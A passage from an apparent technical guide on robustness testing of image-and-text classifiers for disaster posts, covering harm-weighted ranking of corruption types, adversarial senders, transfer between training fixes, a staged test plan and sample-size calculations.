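|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pair | 5% | 20 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Rewritten caption | 30% | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Substituted image | 2% | 25 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Missing image | 10% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

Mismatched pairs account for the most errors, followed closely by rewritten captions, although rewriting has the smallest effect on any one post. Image substitution has the largest effect on any one post but ties for the fewest errors.

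Weighting errors by their cost changes the ranking. Suppose an error after caption rewriting usually puts a post under a neighbouring heading, where staff soon notice it, while an error after image substitution sends a repair crew to an intact bridge. With the costs in the table, image substitution moves to first place and caption rewriting to last. Image substitution stays first as long as each of its errors costs more than 4, so the tester doesn't need an exact figure.

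Costs really belong to kinds of error, such as a missed emergency or a false alarm, and a family can cause several kinds. The full formula for family $j$ is

$$H_j = f_j \sum_k c_k \Delta_{jk}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of posts with the change, $\Delta_{jk}$ is the increase in the rate of error $k$ on those posts, and $c_k$ is the cost of that error.

The inputs to the ranking are uncertain. If annotators find 20 mismatched pairs in 400 posts, the estimated share is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. Mismatches would then cause between 7 and 15 extra errors, so we can't tell from these data whether they do more harm than rewriting.

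The added error also varies by task. In Sharma and Patil's misinformation experiments, removing the image lowered accuracy by an average of 10.0 points on MMFakeBench, 14.2 on VLDBench and 26.6 on MiRAGeNews. If any of these figures replaced the invented 5 points, missing images would cause 10 to 27 extra errors and would rank first or tie for first.

Damage to both image and text needs its own row, with a frequency measured directly. Chen and colleagues ran automatic checks on 5,000 real uploads to a search service, which flagged only the image in 23.5%, only the text in 12.4%, and both in 34.7%. If image and text faults were unrelated, only about 27% of uploads would have both, so multiplying the separate frequencies would give too low a figure. The checks counted very short questions as faulty, so these shares wouldn't carry over to disaster posts.

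### When the sender chooses the input

Weighting each family of changes by its past frequency is wrong when someone is trying to mislead the classifier, because an adversary can use a rare change in every post if it works. The adversary can also switch to another change when the operator fixes the first.

In the table, image substitution affects only 2% of ordinary posts. If hostile senders used it every time, 1,000 of their posts would produce 250 extra errors, compared with 30 from rewriting. Even if only 20 of every 1,000 posts came from such senders, they would add 5 errors, as many as all the ordinary substitutions. These figures are optimistic because they assume that hostile senders pick substitutes no more harmful than ordinary ones.

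For hostile senders, the tester can compare families by the share of posts on which at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, as with repeated rewrites. The tester can also compare the effort each attempt takes. Typing a new caption takes almost no effort, while finding a convincing photograph may take an hour. A service with both kinds of sender needs two rankings, because a small average loss on ordinary posts doesn't make up for a method that works nearly every time for an adversary.

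### Does training against one family help with another?

Some methods help with several kinds of damage at once. *MER-DG* (2026) adds a term to the training loss so that each encoder stays useful without the others. On videos of kitchen activities, strong noise in the video features lowered accuracy by 6.55 points with this method and 7.95 without it. Removing the audio lowered accuracy by 8.55 points with the method and 10.94 without it. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) reports similar benefits for missing inputs and several kinds of corruption, mostly at low to moderate strength. Neither paper trains a model against one family and tests it on another, so these results show a shared benefit rather than transfer. It makes sense that one method can help with both noise and missing inputs, since both leave a classifier with less information from one modality.

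Robustness to changes in one modality does not always extend to the other. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* trains models to make more use of information that the image and text share. The trained models were more robust to corrupted images but performed poorly on corrupted text.

Transfer seems worse for changes in the relation between image and text. Vishwamitra and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training didn't protect models enough against attacks on the link between the modalities. In the sound-swapping experiment described earlier, training a model to answer from the correct modality didn't change its ability to detect mismatches.

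Improving results on one family can even worsen results on another. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) tests a model that relies more on the picture than a comparison model does. Blanking half of the image patches lowered its score by 7.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the comparison model. The paper doesn't present this as a robustness result, since greater use of the picture could explain the larger drop. A developer who trained only to reduce that drop might produce a classifier that ignores pictures. After any fix, the tester should therefore rerun the label-changing tests as well as the family the fix was meant for.

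### A minimal test plan

The order matters because early results determine which later ones are meaningful.

1. Estimate how often each change occurs. Annotators can spot missing images and many mismatches in a sample of posts, but finding old photographs may require an image search, and a finished caption rarely shows whether a chatbot rewrote it.
2. Run the unaltered posts twice, then once through each alteration program with the damage set to zero.
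3. Shuffle the images and remove each modality to measure reliance.
4. Test the label-preserving families, starting with noise and rewriting, which are easy to produce in large numbers.
5. Test label-changing image substitutes and mismatched pairs, with matched controls.
6. Damage both modalities together, using the kinds of damage most common in real posts. Include pairs whose separate drops were small.
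7. Rank the families by expected harm, and add a worst-case search if anyone has a reason to mislead the classifier.
8. Run the held-out family once, after all changes to the classifier are finished.

The sample size depends on the smallest drop that would matter and on how many posts change between right and wrong. For a paired test with an 80% chance of detecting a drop $\delta$ at the 0.05 level,

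$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of posts that change in either direction. The number 7.84 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, from the significance level and the chance of detection.

| Drop to detect | 10% of posts change | 20% of posts change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 posts | 630 posts |
| 3 points | 870 posts | 1,740 posts |
| 2 points | 1,960 posts | 3,920 posts |

A pilot test can supply $d$. On the 728 validation clips in Kong and colleagues' study, removing stretches at 40% turned 22 right answers wrong and 26 wrong answers right, so $d$ was 6.6%. At that value, 728 clips are enough to detect a drop of about 2.7 points. Because clips from the same video are related, the smallest detectable drop is probably somewhat larger.

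Testing many families requires more posts: with 20 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025 and the numbers in the table nearly double. The same formula works approximately for the interaction if $\delta$ is the $\gamma$ to detect and $d$ is the share of posts that contribute +1 or −1. Detecting an interaction of 3 points when 20% of posts contribute takes about 1,740 posts, each run in all four conditions.

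The tester chooses the held-out family before any training or tuning and keeps its examples away from the people who improve the classifier. This family should use a different operation from the others. For a classifier trained on typing errors and paraphrases, moving words into the picture would be a better choice than another style of paraphrase. Once the family's results have influenced a change to the classifier, the family is no longer held out, and the next version needs a new one. Similarly, Kong and colleagues had inspected their test clips during development, so they don't present them as a blind test.

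The published report should give, for each family, the number of posts, the losses and gains, the results by class, and the share of altered posts whose label annotators confirmed. It should also explain how the tester estimated the frequencies and costs, so that readers with different traffic can calculate their own ranking. It should count exclusions separately at each strength. Kang and colleagues, for example, kept 95.6% of their damaged pictures and sounds at the lowest strength but only 63.9% at the highest. For a worst-case search, the report should state the limits on each change, the number of attempts and the success rate. If the classifier is already in use, the tester can leave the successful inputs out of the report and share them privately with the classifier's operator.
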